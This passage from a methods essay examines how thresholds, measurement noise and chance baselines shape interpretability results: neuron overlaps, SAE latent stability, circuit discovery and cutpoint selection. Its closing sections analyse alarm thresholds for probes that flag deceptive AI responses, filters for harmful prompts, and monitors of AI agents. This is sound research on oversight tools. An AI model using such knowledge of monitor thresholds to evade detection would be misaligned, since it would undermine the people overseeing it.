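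The headline figure of "more than fourfold" does not hold. At the 0.1% threshold, the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 5.9 across the six models. Moving the threshold produced a wider range.

The neurons that join at looser thresholds explain why. If two sets of equal size have a Jaccard overlap of J, each shares a fraction 2J / (1 + J) of its members with the other. Applying this to the averages in the table gives a rough count of shared neurons at each threshold. When the threshold moves from 0.05% to 0.1%, the increase in shared neurons equals 23% of the neurons each task gains if the two tasks belong to the same domain, and 7% if they do not. Between 1% and 5%, the figures are 26% and 21%, so the neurons that join last are nearly as likely to be shared with a task from another domain as with one from the same domain. Even the ratio of 1.4 at the 5% threshold is partly due to the small, more specialised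 core that the larger sets still contain.

The overlap expected by chance depends on the pool of neurons from which the sets are drawn. Han and colleagues describe their sets as the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, but the set sizes they give, 1,311 to 2,523, equal 0.1% of all feed-forward neurons. The table uses all neurons as the pool. If every task's set could come only from the same half of those neurons, chance overlap at the 5% threshold would be 5.3% instead of 2.6%.

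A uniform baseline also ignores that the neurons for all three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. If the selected neurons all came from one third of the layers, two random sets drawn from those layers would overlap by 8.1% at the 5% threshold, not far below the 10.2% measured between domains. At the 0.1% threshold, they would overlap by only 0.15%. A stricter baseline would shuffle the selected neurons within each layer, keeping the number in each layer fixed, as Bayram did for attention heads.

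The choice of baseline affects how much of the fall in the ratio chance explains. Subtracting the uniform baseline from both overlaps barely changes the ratio at 5%, from 1.4 to 1.5. Subtracting the hypothetical 8.1% instead raises it to about 2.9. Both ratios are below the fourfold figure at this loosest threshold, but the decline would be less steep with the 8.1% baseline.

### Ratios and differences can move in opposite directions

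Han and colleagues disabled the neurons selected for one task while testing the model on another. To disable a neuron, they replaced its activation with the value it would take on a nearly identical problem with a different answer. The table shows how much accuracy Qwen2.5-32B lost at each threshold.

| Neurons replaced | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domain | Ratio | Difference in points |
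|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As the threshold loosens, the ratio falls to a fifth of its value at the strictest threshold, while the difference nearly doubles. Someone who wants to disable one ability and spare the others would care about the ratio and prefer the strictest threshold, while the loosest would suit someone who wants the largest selective loss in percentage points. Reporting only the ratio or only the difference would mislead readers about whether the effect weakens.

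The averaging method also has to stay the same. For the same model at the same 0.1% threshold, Han and colleagues give a ratio of 9.0 in the sweep and 11.4 in their comparison of models. The first figure matches an average that weights the four domains equally. The second is probably an average over pairs of tasks, which would give more weight to formal reasoning, the domain with 20 of the 46 tasks and the largest losses. A reader who compared the two figures could mistake this difference in averaging for an effect of the threshold.

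### Other measures of agreement

Some studies sort items into more than two types. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, do this for attention heads in models that take both images and text. They replace the image, the text or both with noise, and use the change in each head's output to estimate how much visual and language information the head carries. A head is "visual" or "language" if one kind dominates, "synergy" if it carries a mixture, and "redundant" if it has almost no effect. They recompute the labels as the model generates text.

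The cutoff for a visual or language head is λ times the typical deviation from the median head. Raising λ moves heads that no longer meet the cutoff into the synergy type. Tightening the threshold for one type therefore loosens it for its neighbour, so a sweep should record the new type of each reclassified item.

Qin and colleagues checked their labels by changing other parts of the method and counting how many labels stayed the same over about 9,000 tokens. Agreement with the default was 92% to 95% for other ways of masking the inputs and 96% to 98% for other measures of similarity. These figures also need a chance baseline, because labels agree easily when one type is common. A head counts as redundant, for instance, if its score is more than three standard deviations below the mean. Qin and colleagues argue that the scores are close to normally distributed, in which case only about 0.1%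 of heads would be redundant. A rule that never labelled a head redundant would then match the default about 99.9% of the time, while the alternatives they tried for the noise used in this step matched it only 95% to 97% of the time. The scores may well have a longer tail than a normal distribution, and the share of heads labelled redundant would show whether they do.

They report that the sizes of the types change "moderately" when the thresholds change. At the default thresholds, visual information made up 44% of the combined visual and language information in synergy heads when the model wrote correct words, and 31% when it wrote hallucinated words, which the image does not support. When they changed λ and the cutoff for redundant heads separately, this gap stayed between 13 and 24 points. It was smallest at the default, so the choice of default did not exaggerate the finding.

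The sweep also includes an infinite λ, which removes the cutoff. Every head that carries both kinds of information and isn't redundant then counts as a synergy head, and the gap is still about 17 points. This is good evidence that the choice of λ doesn't create the finding. It also raises doubt about whether the category matters, because the shift towards language appears even when synergy heads aren't separated from the more one-sided ones. Measuring the same ratio in the heads that the default rule excludes would show whether the shift is specific to synergy heads.

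Rank correlation is another common measure. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of two language models that, if damaged, would produce language like that of people with aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. They fine-tuned each model on speech from people with Broca's aphasia, who speak haltingly, or Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but often without clear meaning. They then ranked each model's units by how much they contributed to this training and kept the top 2%. In one model, the units were 1,024 small subnetworks called experts, so the top 2% was about 20 of them.

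Wang and colleagues computed a profile of the selected units at each of several thresholds from 0.5% to 10%. Each profile gave the units' average importance for each of nine types of grammatical phenomenon. Every profile between 1% and 5% had a rank correlation above 0.85 with the profile at 2%. They concluded that the pattern is not sensitive to the threshold.

The top 2% of units is part of the top 5%, so the profiles of the two sets would be correlated even if the ranking were meaningless. If n units are drawn at random and then more are added to make m, the averages of the two sets have an expected correlation of about √(n/m). That is 0.71 for 1% and 2%, 0.82 for 2% and 3%, and 0.63 for 2% and 5%. The measured correlations exceed these values, but by much less than they exceed zero, and a rank correlation based on nine points has a wide margin of error. In the model without experts, the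 profiles for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were also very similar to each other, so a stable profile there may reflect units that matter for grammar in general.

The measure of damage also has a threshold, with a score below 93.8 on a text version of a clinical test counting as aphasia. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so raising this threshold by 0.2 would classify at least one of them as aphasic.

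### A threshold on the result

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) identify a model's "critical neurons" by first adding noise to its input and ranking its neurons by how much their activations change. They then silence the top-ranked neuron, the top two, and so on, until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has risen by a factor of 10^ε. The neurons silenced by then are the critical ones. With ε = 1, a tenfold rise, the number of critical neurons ranged from 3 to 45 across 21 models.

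Here a higher threshold gives a larger category, because the model's performance has to fall further before the search stops. The size of the increase depends on whether performance declines gradually or collapses. Qin and colleagues silenced every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Silencing the most damaging three raised perplexity from 17.9 to 24.9, while silencing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Any threshold ε from 0.15 to 4.9 would therefore give the same four neurons on that text. In Llama-3.2-3B, the count also stays the same for any ε from 0.4 to 4.4.

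The count is less secure in Qwen2.5-32B, which has 45 critical neurons. Silencing them multiplied perplexity by 13.6 on one dataset but by only 8.6 on another, and the category is defined by a tenfold rise. The second figure can fall below the threshold because Qin and colleagues applied the threshold to a single passage of 30 tokens. A slightly higher ε might well have required more than 45 neurons.

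How far perplexity rises past the threshold helps show whether a model declines gradually or collapses. If performance declines a little with each neuron, the search stops just past a tenfold rise. If it collapses, the rise can be enormous, as in Gemma-7B, where three neurons raised perplexity by more than 20 orders of magnitude. In four of the 21 models, including the three with the most critical neurons, the rise on the first dataset was less than a hundredfold. These four may decline more gradually than the others, although Qin and colleagues describe sharp collapse in all the models they tested. The counts of 3 and 45 critical neurons therefore may not describe the same phenomenon.

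### How a sweep can mislead

A sweep can't reveal a weakness outside its range. If Han and colleagues had stopped at 0.1%, the ratio of overlaps would have fallen from 5.4 to 4.3, and "more than fourfold" would have looked robust. They went to 5%, a hundred times the strictest threshold, and published figures that undercut their headline claim. In the aphasia study, the thresholds ran from 0.5% to 10%, but the claim of a correlation above 0.85 covers only 1% to 5%. When Wang and colleagues damaged the units, they stopped at 2%. In the model with experts, the gap between the two kinds of aphasia was still widening at that point, so readers can't tell whether it would have kept growing or closed.

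A result can stay statistically significant while the size of the effect changes. Han and colleagues obtained their p-values by shuffling the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and checking how often a shuffle gave a difference as large as the real one. The same test was significant for GPT-2 (p = 0.0003), a small, older model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. Its ratio of overlaps was 2.7, and most of the effect came from the language tasks. To distinguish GPT-2 from the larger models, Han and colleagues relied on effect size, measured as a difference in standard deviations, which was 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the others. Readers could have learned very little about how far the ratio fell from four p-values below 0.0001, but the table also gives the ratios.

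A sweep is a much weaker test of the default threshold if researchers also use it to choose that default. Wang and colleagues cite the stability of the profiles as support for their 2% threshold, but they measured stability by comparing the other profiles with the one at 2%. A threshold near the middle of the range will tend to look stable whatever the data, because the set it selects shares more members with the sets at both ends than a set selected at an extreme threshold does. With random units, the expected correlation is 0.45 between the profiles at 2% and 10%, and 0.22 between those at 0.5% and 10%.

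Qin and colleagues chose their noise level for finding critical neurons in a similar way. In one model, the number of critical neurons fluctuated at low noise levels and stayed at 7 from level 5 upwards, so they used level 5. This is a sensible way to tune a method, but the plateau can't count as independent evidence for the 7 neurons because they used it to choose the level. A separate check provides better evidence, since they found the same neurons with different kinds of text and in five languages.

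A finding can also hold up when the threshold is varied even though the category has the wrong name. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the image regions where a unit of a vision network was most active with regions that people had labelled as "dog", "lamp" and so on. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the Jaccard overlap of the two regions, counted in pixels over a whole dataset, was above 0.04. They reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of the networks stable.

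An overlap of 0.04 is far above chance but allows many errors. The method treats a unit as active in the 0.5% of locations where its response is strongest. For a concept that also covers 0.5% of the pixels, the overlap expected by chance is 0.0025, so a unit that just reaches 0.04 does 16 times better than chance. Yet only 7.7% of that unit's active area falls on the concept.

In *Are There Any "Object Detectors" in the Hidden Layers of CNNs Trained to Identify Objects or Scenes?*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether units are detectors in the ordinary sense. They measured how often each unit responded to images that contained its object and how often to images that did not. The most selective units in the network AlexNet missed many images of their object, responded to many images without it, or both. Units in two other networks that earlier researchers had called object detectors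 also did poorly. Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The ranking of networks could still be stable, because a network can have more units above the threshold than other networks do, whether the threshold is 0.04 or any other value, even if none of those units reliably detects an object.

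## Separating the effect of the threshold from noise in the score

A threshold sweep treats every item's score as fixed, but most scores change when researchers measure them again. Rewording the prompts, sampling different text or rerunning a judge model shifts each score a little, so items near the threshold can change category even if the threshold stays the same. Two studies may therefore disagree about which items belong in a category because they used different thresholds, or because they used the same threshold on noisy scores.

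### How many items a second measurement reclassifies

Suppose researchers measure every item twice, both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is r. If the category is the top half each time, the share of items that change category is

arccos(r) / π

with the angle in radians. At r = 0.9 this is 0.451 / 3.142, or 14%. The formula comes from geometry. We can picture each item as a random point on a plane and its two scores as its positions along two axes that meet at an angle of arccos(r). An item changes category if it lies above the midpoint of one axis and below the midpoint of the other. This happens in two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the axes. The points spread evenly in all directions, so the wedges contain 2 arccos(r) / 2π of them.

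Noise does more damage to small categories. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the mean and S(t) is the share of items above it, the fraction of members that drop out on the second measurement is

1 / (2π S(t)) × ∫ exp(−t² / (1 + cos θ)) dθ, with θ running from 0 to arccos(r)

At t = 0 this gives the first formula again. The table shows the fraction for three sizes of category.

| Correlation between measurements | Top half | Top 5% | Top 0.1% |
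|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 50% | 74% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 36% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 12% | 19% |

If two measurements of 10,000 items correlate at r = 0.9, a top-5% category has 500 members, and 181 of them (36%) drop out on the second measurement. Another 181 items replace them, so the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of members is 0.47. Only 3.6% of all items have changed category, so reporting 96.4% agreement would hide this turnover. Raising the threshold on the original scores from 1.645 to about 1.85 would also remove 36% of the members.

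High scores tend to regress to the mean on a second measurement, because they are partly due to luck that doesn't carry over. In this example, an item exactly at the threshold has an expected second score of 0.9 × 1.645, or 1.48, so it drops out 65% of the time rather than 50%.

### Margins in TopK autoencoders

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of instability in TopK sparse autoencoders, where a latent is active on an input only if its score is positive and among the k largest. The top-k condition makes the threshold depend on the other latents, so a latent can switch off because their scores rose. A latent's margin is its score minus the highest score outside the top k.

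The researchers trained the autoencoders on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o write two paraphrases of each of 150 texts, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and kept 295 pairs. Feature sensitivity is the probability that a latent active on a text is still active on its paraphrase. Rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, were less stable than common ones, which were active on at least half of inputs and nearly always stable.

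Developers usually raise k and the width of the dictionary together, so Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders with every combination of three widths and three values of k, three times each. Width made little difference, and k mattered much more. Rare latents had an average sensitivity of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 at widths of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288.

| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near-tie at the threshold |
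|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

In a near-tie, the last score selected and the first one rejected differ by less than 0.01. At the largest width, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k grew, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would lead to the setting with the least stable rare latents.

The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain because Huang and colleagues report two sensitivities for the same setting. At a width of 12,288 and k = 128, they list 0.585 in one comparison and 0.454 in another, both averaged over five training runs with the same reconstruction error and supposedly the same test. The difference of 0.13 is almost as large as the whole effect of k. The lower figure fits the experiment better. If 0.585 were right, the other two settings at that width would have to average about 0.56 to produce the reported mean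 of 0.570, and sensitivity there would not have fallen with k.

The link between margin and dropout is on firmer ground. If a paraphrase changes a latent's margin m by an amount η, the latent drops out when η is below −m. If η is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of this is

Φ((−m − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A smaller margin therefore means a higher risk. Huang and colleagues sorted the latents selected on the original texts into eight equal groups by margin. In the group closest to the threshold, 94.1% dropped out on the paraphrase, in the fifth group 44.7%, and in the farthest 0.6%.

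The 94.1% is probably too high. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs, so they seem to include every selected latent, even those that had negative scores and were never active. The eight rates would also imply that margin predicts dropout with an AUROC of about 0.90, but Huang and colleagues report 0.728 for this layer and 0.747 to 0.850 for six others.

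Their check on a JumpReLU autoencoder, where each latent has its own fixed threshold, avoids this difficulty because it covers only latents that were active on the original text. It used a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and 148 pairs of texts.

| Margin on the original text | Cases | Dropped out on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.196 | 918 | 61.8% |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 1,376 | 48.5% |
| 0.546 to 1.411 | 2,292 | 28.6% |
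| 1.411 to 3.131 | 2,294 | 11.3% |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 1,376 | 3.8% |
| 7.584 and above | 918 | 1.5% |

These rates add up to about 2,214 dropouts, or 24% of the cases. Raising every latent's threshold by a little over 0.5 would cause as many dropouts, but it would remove only a little over half of the latents that dropped out on the paraphrase, because the rest had margins too large.

Huang and colleagues trained the autoencoder to leave a wider gap at the threshold. This halved the share of near-ties but lowered the sensitivity of rare latents by 15.6 points and quadrupled the reconstruction error. They had more success with a training term that penalises an active latent if its score on the paraphrase isn't clearly above the scores just below the threshold. This raised sensitivity by 12.3 points on the texts they used to choose its settings and by 8.83 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, on new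 ones. The share of near-ties stayed at 54%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, sensitivity rose by only 1.7 points, and in Gemma 2 9B it fell by 0.8 points.

### When a paraphrase changes more than noise

A paraphrase preserves the meaning of a text as a whole, but a latent may encode something else, such as a particular word or a grammatical construction. If a latent responds to the word "summit" and the paraphrase uses "meeting", the latent should switch off, and it would be a mistake to count this as noise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may encode wording, but their data don't show how many.

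Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, partly avoided the problem by having a language model write new passages instead of rewriting a text. They showed the model 15 passages on which a latent was active and asked for ten more of the same kind. If the original passages have a word in common, the new ones can keep it. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it is active.

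The researchers applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check whether poorly generated passages explained the low sensitivity, they asked people to compare passages with a latent's known examples without telling them where each passage came from. The raters called 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. The test included only 62 failed passages, but its results make poor generation an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

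The category "insensitive latent" is noisy because each score is based on ten passages. A latent that truly responds to 60% of such passages would score 0.5 or less 37% of the time, but 0.2 or less only about 1% of the time. The finding of 23 latents is therefore much more reliable than the finding of 82. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude many latents, including 79% of those in the widest autoencoders, mostly because they activated too rarely or because a shortened passage no longer activated them.

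Tian and colleagues found that wider autoencoders had lower average sensitivity across seven types, while Huang and colleagues report a small effect of width. A small decline with each increase in width would fit both results, since the widest autoencoder Tian and colleagues used had about 80 times as many latents as the widest one for GPT-2. In Gemma 2 9B, where Huang and colleagues quadrupled the width to 65,536 and held k at 64, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.672 to 0.647.

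Huang and colleagues also tested each text against a paraphrase of a different text, which helps show how much a latent's activity depends on meaning. Rare latents active on the original were active on 69.0% of its own paraphrases and 45.2% of the mismatched ones, so much of their apparent stability doesn't depend on content. The repair raised the first figure by 6.5 points and the second by 5.5, so it may mostly have made these latents active on more texts of any kind. However, Huang and colleagues report few false activations on unrelated text in a separate check.

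Researchers also compare whole sets of active latents, and those change even with very small edits. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) started from sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives, one at a time. In 200 such sequences, the adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, and the share grew with each adjective. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the latents for "shovel" to stay active and others to join them. Sufficiently wide autoencoders came close to this result in a toy model with known features.

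Bolik and colleagues also looked at the scores of the lost latents. Of those that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. This suggests that the scores fell below the threshold without active suppression. The evidence would be stronger if we knew what share of all inactive latents have scores near zero. Because an adjective adds meaning, which a paraphrase shouldn't, the 20% to 60% isn't an estimate of measurement noise. It does make Jaccard overlap between active sets a poor measure of similarity in meaning, and Bolik and colleagues found that such overlaps barely correlated with people's judgements of how typical an item is of its category.

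### Circuits under resampled data and changed settings

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. One common method, EAP-IG, computes an attribution score for every connection, averages it over many examples and keeps the connections with the largest scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested how much the resulting circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

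The scores themselves were noisy. When Méloux and colleagues measured a connection's effect exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With the faster approximation that most researchers use, it often exceeded the mean. They then resampled the original examples with replacement to make 100 new datasets and found a circuit from each. The circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

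Circuits from paraphrased prompts had a higher average overlap, 0.799, and Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording. However, they did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, one of their three tasks, so the two averages cover different tasks. Part of the difference may come from leaving that task out.

Changing the settings of the method had larger effects. In one task, the model has to complete a date range with a later year. One combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, and the two shared 3 connections (a Jaccard overlap of 0.086). Given their difference in size, the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Restricting the model to one circuit changed its answer on 19% of examples, and restricting it to the other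 changed its answer on 20%.

Researchers disagree about what differences between discovered circuits mean. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute some of the variation to the method and some to the model. When they used a more accurate attribution score, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much, and often more. But for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts split into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, averaging over paraphrases would mix two real categories instead of reducing noise in one.

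Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn against assuming that different circuits are different mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that involved copying either common or rare words. Circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but those found with one kind of word also worked on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same kind of word also gave different circuits that did the same computation. The same test would help with sentence templates. If a circuit from one template works on the other, differences between the templates' circuits are weak evidence for two mechanisms.

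A result derived from a circuit can likewise be more stable than the circuit itself. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports that circuits found from two different samples of examples had overlaps of 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on another. The vectors built from them to change the model's behaviour were much more alike, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector averages the directions of many latents, so replacing a few latents hardly changes the vector.

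Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. As in a threshold sweep, this overlap needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found under many defensible choices of data and method, and reports an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. If instability here is one minus the Jaccard overlap, the random circuits overlapped by 0.58. Because large circuits overlap more by chance, they can reach a fixed bar of 0.8 far more easily than small ones. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), the overlap between repeated runs on vision models also rose steadily with the number of images.

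### Finding and reporting the borderline items

To separate noise from the effect of the threshold, researchers can keep the threshold fixed and score the same items again in several ways. Paraphrases show how much the score depends on wording, resampled data shows how much it depends on the particular examples, and new random seeds show how much it depends on randomness in sampling or training. It makes sense to report these separately, because more data reduces one kind of noise and may not reduce another. For autoencoders, a new training seed gives a new dictionary, so researchers first have to match its latents to the old ones. All of these checks use the same kind of data, so they don't test whether a threshold works on a different population.

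Researchers can then plot the share of items that change category against their original distance from the threshold. If nearly all the changes occur close to the threshold, the score is sound and only the items near the threshold are doubtful. If items far from it change as well, the paraphrases may be changing what the score measures, or the score may be unreliable throughout. The plot should include items that enter the category as well as those that leave it, whereas feature sensitivity counts only the latents that leave.

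In the example with 10,000 items and r = 0.9, suppose that other researchers have used thresholds between 1.6 and 1.7, so the threshold sweep covers that range. Raising the threshold from 1.645 to 1.7 removes 11% of the members, while measuring again replaces 36% of them. Better measurement would then make membership more stable than a better argument for 1.645 would. If the errors are independent, averaging four measurements of each item reduces the share replaced to 19%, because two such averages correlate at 0.97, compared with 0.9 for two single measurements.

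The same example shows how wide the doubtful region can be. Suppose researchers call an item borderline if it has more than a 10% chance of changing category on a second measurement. About 1,065 items, those scoring between 1.21 and 2.45, are then borderline, and more than half of them fall below the threshold. Only 72 of the category's 500 members score above this band and are clear members.

With an absolute threshold, noise can also make a small category larger, because it spreads the scores out so that more of them exceed the threshold. In this example, 5% of the noisy scores are above 1.645, but only 4.1% of the noise-free scores would be.

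Researchers can also leave borderline items unclassified. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this for parts of circuits. They run the usual circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, leaving each example out with probability 0.6. They count a component as part of the circuit if the method selects it in more than 95% of runs, exclude it if the method selects it in fewer than 5%, and otherwise leave it unclassified. The actual rule is slightly stricter, to allow for the limited number of runs.

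This comes with a guarantee. With probability p of leaving out each example and a required share τ of consistent runs, the decisions stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, for any change of up to

log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

examples. The settings above give 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. Leaving out 90% of the examples would extend it to five, but the method would have much less data in each run.

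Leaving out the doubtful components made the circuits smaller without reducing their accuracy. In a vision network, the best circuits for recognising a class of object used 34% of the components instead of 70%, and their accuracy rose from 83% to 95%. For a language task in GPT-2, the circuit shrank from 30% of the connections to 13% with no loss of accuracy. In the circuit for "digital watch", the components that Anani and colleagues left out responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches. These components may have been borderline because their scores depended on which pictures were in the sample.

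Abstaining replaces one threshold with two, here 5% and 95% of runs, and an item can be close to either. But a component that drops from 96% to 94% of runs only moves from "in the circuit" to "undecided". It would have to fall below 5% before the method labelled it "out". Reporting how many items are in, out and undecided also gives readers the range within which the category's size could lie. Dropping the undecided items without counting them would hide that range.

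## Choosing a threshold without fitting it to the result

A sweep shows how a finding varies across thresholds, but most studies still need a single threshold for their main result, and a monitor needs one to trigger alarms. Researchers use several rules to choose this threshold, some of which make the result look stronger than it is.

### What the common rules assume

Suppose a probe scores 10,000 responses, of which 9,900 are honest and 100 are deceptive. The honest responses' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the deceptive responses' scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is 0.92. Eight common ways of setting a threshold give very different categories.

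| Rule | Threshold | Deceptive responses caught | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest TPR − FPR (the Youden index) | 1.00 | 84 | 1,571 |
| FPR of 5% | 1.64 | 64 | 495 |
| A convention of 2.0 | 2.00 | 50 | 225 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 2.06 | 48 | 196 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs as much as ten false alarms | 2.15 | 44 | 158 |
| FPR of 1% | 2.33 | 37 | 99 |
| Top 1% of scores | 2.46 | 32 | 68 |
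| Highest accuracy | 3.30 | 10 | 5 |

Accuracy, explicit error weights and the Youden index differ only in how they weigh misses against false alarms. Maximising accuracy counts all errors equally, so it flags a response only if the response is more likely deceptive than honest. When deception is rare, this rule flags almost nothing. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to flag any response with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being deceptive. Maximising the Youden index flags every response whose chance of being deceptive is above the base rate, which is 1% here. This treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, though few people who use the index choose that ratio deliberately.

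Thresholds set by convention or quantile use no information about errors, which is a weakness if the threshold has to serve a practical purpose. But researchers can't tune them to the result. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, accepted splitting patients into three equal groups because researchers specify the groups without examining the data. A convention also makes studies easier to compare, provided the score means the same thing in each.

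A threshold set at the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation adapts to the scale of the scores, but the share of scores above it depends heavily on the shape of their distribution. With a multiple of three, 0.13% of a normal distribution lies above the threshold, compared with 1.8% of an exponential one. The rule can also fail for latents, which are zero on most inputs. If a latent has an activation of 1 on at least 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its mean plus three standard deviations is at least 1, so the latent never exceeds its threshold.

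Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, compared several of these rules in a filter for harmful prompts. The filter used 134 latents that respond to harmful themes. A latent counted as firing when its activation exceeded a threshold set from its past values, which was either a quantile, the maximum, or the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They then searched for the settings that gave the largest true positive rate minus false positive rate. The best filter set each threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and blocked a prompt if at least eight latents fired on the same token. It blocked 78.8% of 250 harmful prompts and 21.6% of 250 harmless ones. The difference of 57.2 points is probably optimistic, because the search appears to have used the test prompts. The training prompts were all harmful, so they could not supply a false positive rate, and Aswal and Hudelot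 describe no harmless prompts outside the test set.

For comparison, they tested Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. It blocked 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, so its Youden index is lower than the filter's. If 1% of 10,000 prompts were harmful, the filter would block about 40 more harmful prompts than Llama Guard and about 2,140 more harmless ones. The filter would then be the better choice only if letting a harmful prompt through is at least 54 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

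Medicine has similar trade-offs. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends a threshold that catches most patients when a disease is dangerous or grows quickly, even if it produces many false positives. When the treatment is risky, false positives should be rare. The harm from each kind of error is often hard to quantify, so a false-positive budget is useful when the operator knows only how many false alarms people can review. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) describes both approaches for monitors of AI agents but uses a budget, because the study did not measure the burden of reviewing alarms or blocking actions.

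### Trading the number of latents for their quality

When there are no true labels, researchers sometimes choose a threshold by balancing two desirable properties. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* for RouteSAE, a sparse autoencoder that selects one layer of the model for each input. To interpret a latent, they collected the passages on which its activation exceeded a threshold, and dropped latents with fewer than four such passages. GPT-4o then rated the interpretability of a sample of the remaining latents from 1 to 5. Raising the threshold gave higher ratings but left fewer latents, so they chose 15 as a balance.

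At this threshold, RouteSAE had more than 4,000 latents, a TopK autoencoder had more than 3,000, and a crosscoder (here, one that reads several layers of a single model) had only about 200. RouteSAE's latents also had the highest ratings, above 4.4, while the crosscoder's were around 3.9. But Shi and colleagues chose 15 by looking at RouteSAE's trade-off, and an activation of 15 may not be equally strict for other architectures. They suspect that the best threshold for the crosscoder is lower and say the comparison may not reflect the crosscoder's ability to find good latents.

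It would be fairer to set each method's threshold so that the same number of latents remain, and then compare the ratings. The comparison with TopK is stronger than the one with the crosscoder, because RouteSAE had both more latents and higher ratings than TopK. But it still depends on a single threshold, and each rating is the average for a random sample of 100 latents.

### Why the best-looking threshold exaggerates a result

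Cancer researchers often ask whether a tumour marker, such as the amount of a protein in the blood, predicts how long patients survive. Many have split patients into two groups at each observed value of the marker, tested whether survival differed between the groups, and reported the value with the smallest P-value as the "optimal" cutpoint. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) explain what is wrong with this method in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*.

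A single test should give a P-value below 0.05 in 5% of cases when a marker has no relation to survival. The search involves many tests, any of which could show a difference by chance. According to Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, this raises the false-positive rate to about 40%. That is the rate for ten independent tests, even though the search tries dozens of cutpoints, because neighbouring cutpoints divide the patients almost identically and give similar results. The smallest P-value in the search has to be about 0.002 to be as convincing as a P-value of 0.05 from a single test.

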